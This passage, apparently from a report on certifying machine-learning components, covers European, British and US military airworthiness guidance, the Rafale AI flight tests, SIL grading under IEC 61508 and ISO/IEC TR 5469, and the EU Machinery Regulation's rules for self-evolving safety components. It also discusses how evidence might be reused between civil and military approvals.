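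A military operator would therefore want to retrain its networks often. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect more frequent updates than in civil aviation, and think the draft standard, which does not cover learning in flight, may need changes to permit them. Faster administration would help. The Department of the Air Force reported a 77% improvement in software update time for its T-7A trainer after partly introducing a simpler process for contractor-owned aircraft. But each new version of a network still needs its own tests, and the old test images may no longer be suitable after a change of tactics.

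### European and British guidance

The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) gives national authorities a common set of criteria to choose from. The criteria are aligned with version C of the American handbook, which the United States has since replaced. According to De Cacqueray and colleagues, using these criteria with EASA's AI specifications may not be enough, and new military standards may have to cover robustness in combat and mission needs. The agency also led a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries that published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. The white paper collects relevant standards, identifies requirements and recommends research as a basis for future standards, but applicants cannot yet certify anything against it.

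*Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis, found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones. It proposed a NATO standardisation agreement, which would spare each country from writing its own rules.

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, its general directive for AI. It covers governance, ethics, development and assurance, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a learned component on a British military aircraft still has to satisfy the Military Aviation Authority.

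### Flying on a Rafale without a certificate

In September 2026, the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter. It developed one in-house and the other with the electronics company Thales. According to CNA's *Dassault Aviation tests AI algorithms on Rafale fighter jet* (2026), the company considers both mature enough for future Rafale upgrades, but gave no details of the tests or what the algorithms do. The Greek magazine ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (2026) notes that there is still no contract, certification or operational use.

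Such flights can show that the software runs on the aircraft's computers and works with real sensors. Before permitting them, an authority has to be satisfied that the test is safe, which is much easier than approving the function. Engineers can restrict the flight to good weather, use specially trained pilots, and make sure the crew can switch the algorithm off, but a squadron may have none of these protections. The American system would use a flight release for such a test, and the British rules, in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5000 Series* (2026), include a separate permit to fly for development. "Flight-tested" therefore indicates how far a project has come, but not how often the algorithm is wrong or whether anyone has accepted its errors in service.

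### Safety functions in a factory

A factory might use a camera to stop a robot arm when a person comes near, as in Felderer's experiments with risk-driven testing. Engineers call this functional safety, because people's safety depends on the system functioning correctly. The basic international standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have derived their own standards from it.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade safety functions from 1 to 4. A SIL depends on how much risk the function has to remove, unlike a DAL, which depends on the worst effect of a failure. Suppose a machine without protection would kill someone once in ten years, and the company aims for no more than one death in 50,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That requires SIL 3, which covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If a fence already prevents nine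 out of ten accidents, the function may fail once in 500 times, and SIL 2 is enough.

For functions needed more than once a year, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The range for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 extends down to 10⁻⁹, the figure used for catastrophic failures in aviation.

These numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Mistakes in design or software are systematic failures, and the standard controls them by prescribing how carefully engineers must work at each level. Aviation makes the same distinction, and networks cause the same problem in both fields. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and the network misses one in 10,000, it fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours. SIL 2 permits at most one such failure in a million hours. A calculation that included only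 the camera's electronics could still give a figure within SIL 2, because it would leave out the network's mistakes, which are systematic.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discusses AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and advises against that use from SIL 2 upwards. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is more helpful. It first classifies systems by how they use AI: as part of a safety function, as a development tool, or in a separate function that may or may not affect safety. It then divides the technology into three classes. Existing standards suffice for Class I. They do not suffice for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence. No such methods are known for Class III. A network that detects people would usually belong to Class II at best, and the class may depend on how well engineers can restrict its surroundings. For example,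 a fixed camera above a fenced robot has a much smaller ODD than a camera on an aircraft.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include them, but it was still a draft when ELISA described its appendix on AI tools in 2026.

### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers a robot that drills holes in an aircraft's wing, but not the aircraft. For most machines, the manufacturer can assess its own design and sign a declaration of conformity. For safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, an independent organisation called a notified body must instead examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. The same requirement applies when such systems are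 built into a complete machine.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. The machine must stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. The limits on movement are close to the runtime assurance used for aircraft, since they hold whatever the network has learned.

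The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but arguably not one that finished learning before the sale, even though most of the difficulties in certifying networks apply equally to both. A manufacturer that relied on this reading could avoid the outside examination but would still have to show that the safety function works.

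| | Civil aviation | US military aviation | Machinery in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | The authority decides whether the design complies | A named official, whose rank rises with the risk | The manufacturer, after an outside examination for self-evolving safety components |
| How engineers grade it | Severity sets the permitted probability and the DAL | Severity and probability give a level from low to high; software has a criticality index | The risk reduction needed sets the SIL |
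| Evidence | Compliance with every applicable rule, plus learning assurance as proposed | Compliance with adapted criteria, and a risk assessment for each gap | Risk assessment, technical documents and functional safety evidence |
| May the model change in service? | Not under the current proposals; a retrained model needs new assurance | No general ban, but changes need an assessment and may need new approval | Yes, within limits that the manufacturer has assessed in advance |

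Machinery has the most permissive rule on learning in service, probably because stopping is usually safe. A robot arm can halt whenever its monitor cannot confirm that the arm is operating safely, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying until it can land.

### What a company can use twice

The Department of Defense allows its authorities to base a military approval on an FAA certificate once they have resolved any differences in the aircraft's configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment. The Air Force requires programmes to obtain FAA certification for aircraft that mainly carry passengers, but it never treats an FAA certificate as sufficient by itself.

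The helicopter weight estimator shows how this could work for a learned component. Airbus might want to install it in a military version of the same helicopter. If the network and the onboard computer stayed the same, the method of managing data, the proof that no number overflows and the tests that check for an exact copy of the network on that computer would largely carry over. The mean error of 1.9% would not, because equipment mounted outside the fuselage adds drag and a military crew may take off more steeply, which changes the relation between power and weight. Airbus would need data from new take-offs to test the network and probably to train it.

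Reusing military evidence for civil certification is harder than the reverse. A civil authority has no reason to accept a risk because a military commander did, and it cannot assess test data that the company is not allowed to show it. Flight hours from a military drone may also be poor evidence of how a system would perform in a light aircraft near a gliding club. Daedalean, which moved into defence while its civil traffic detector was awaiting approval, would face these problems if it later offered its military results as civil evidence.

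A company that hopes to serve both markets therefore has good reason to keep civil-standard records from the start, even if its first customer does not ask for them. Although it can repeat a test years later, it cannot reconstruct which images the developers had seen when they chose the network.
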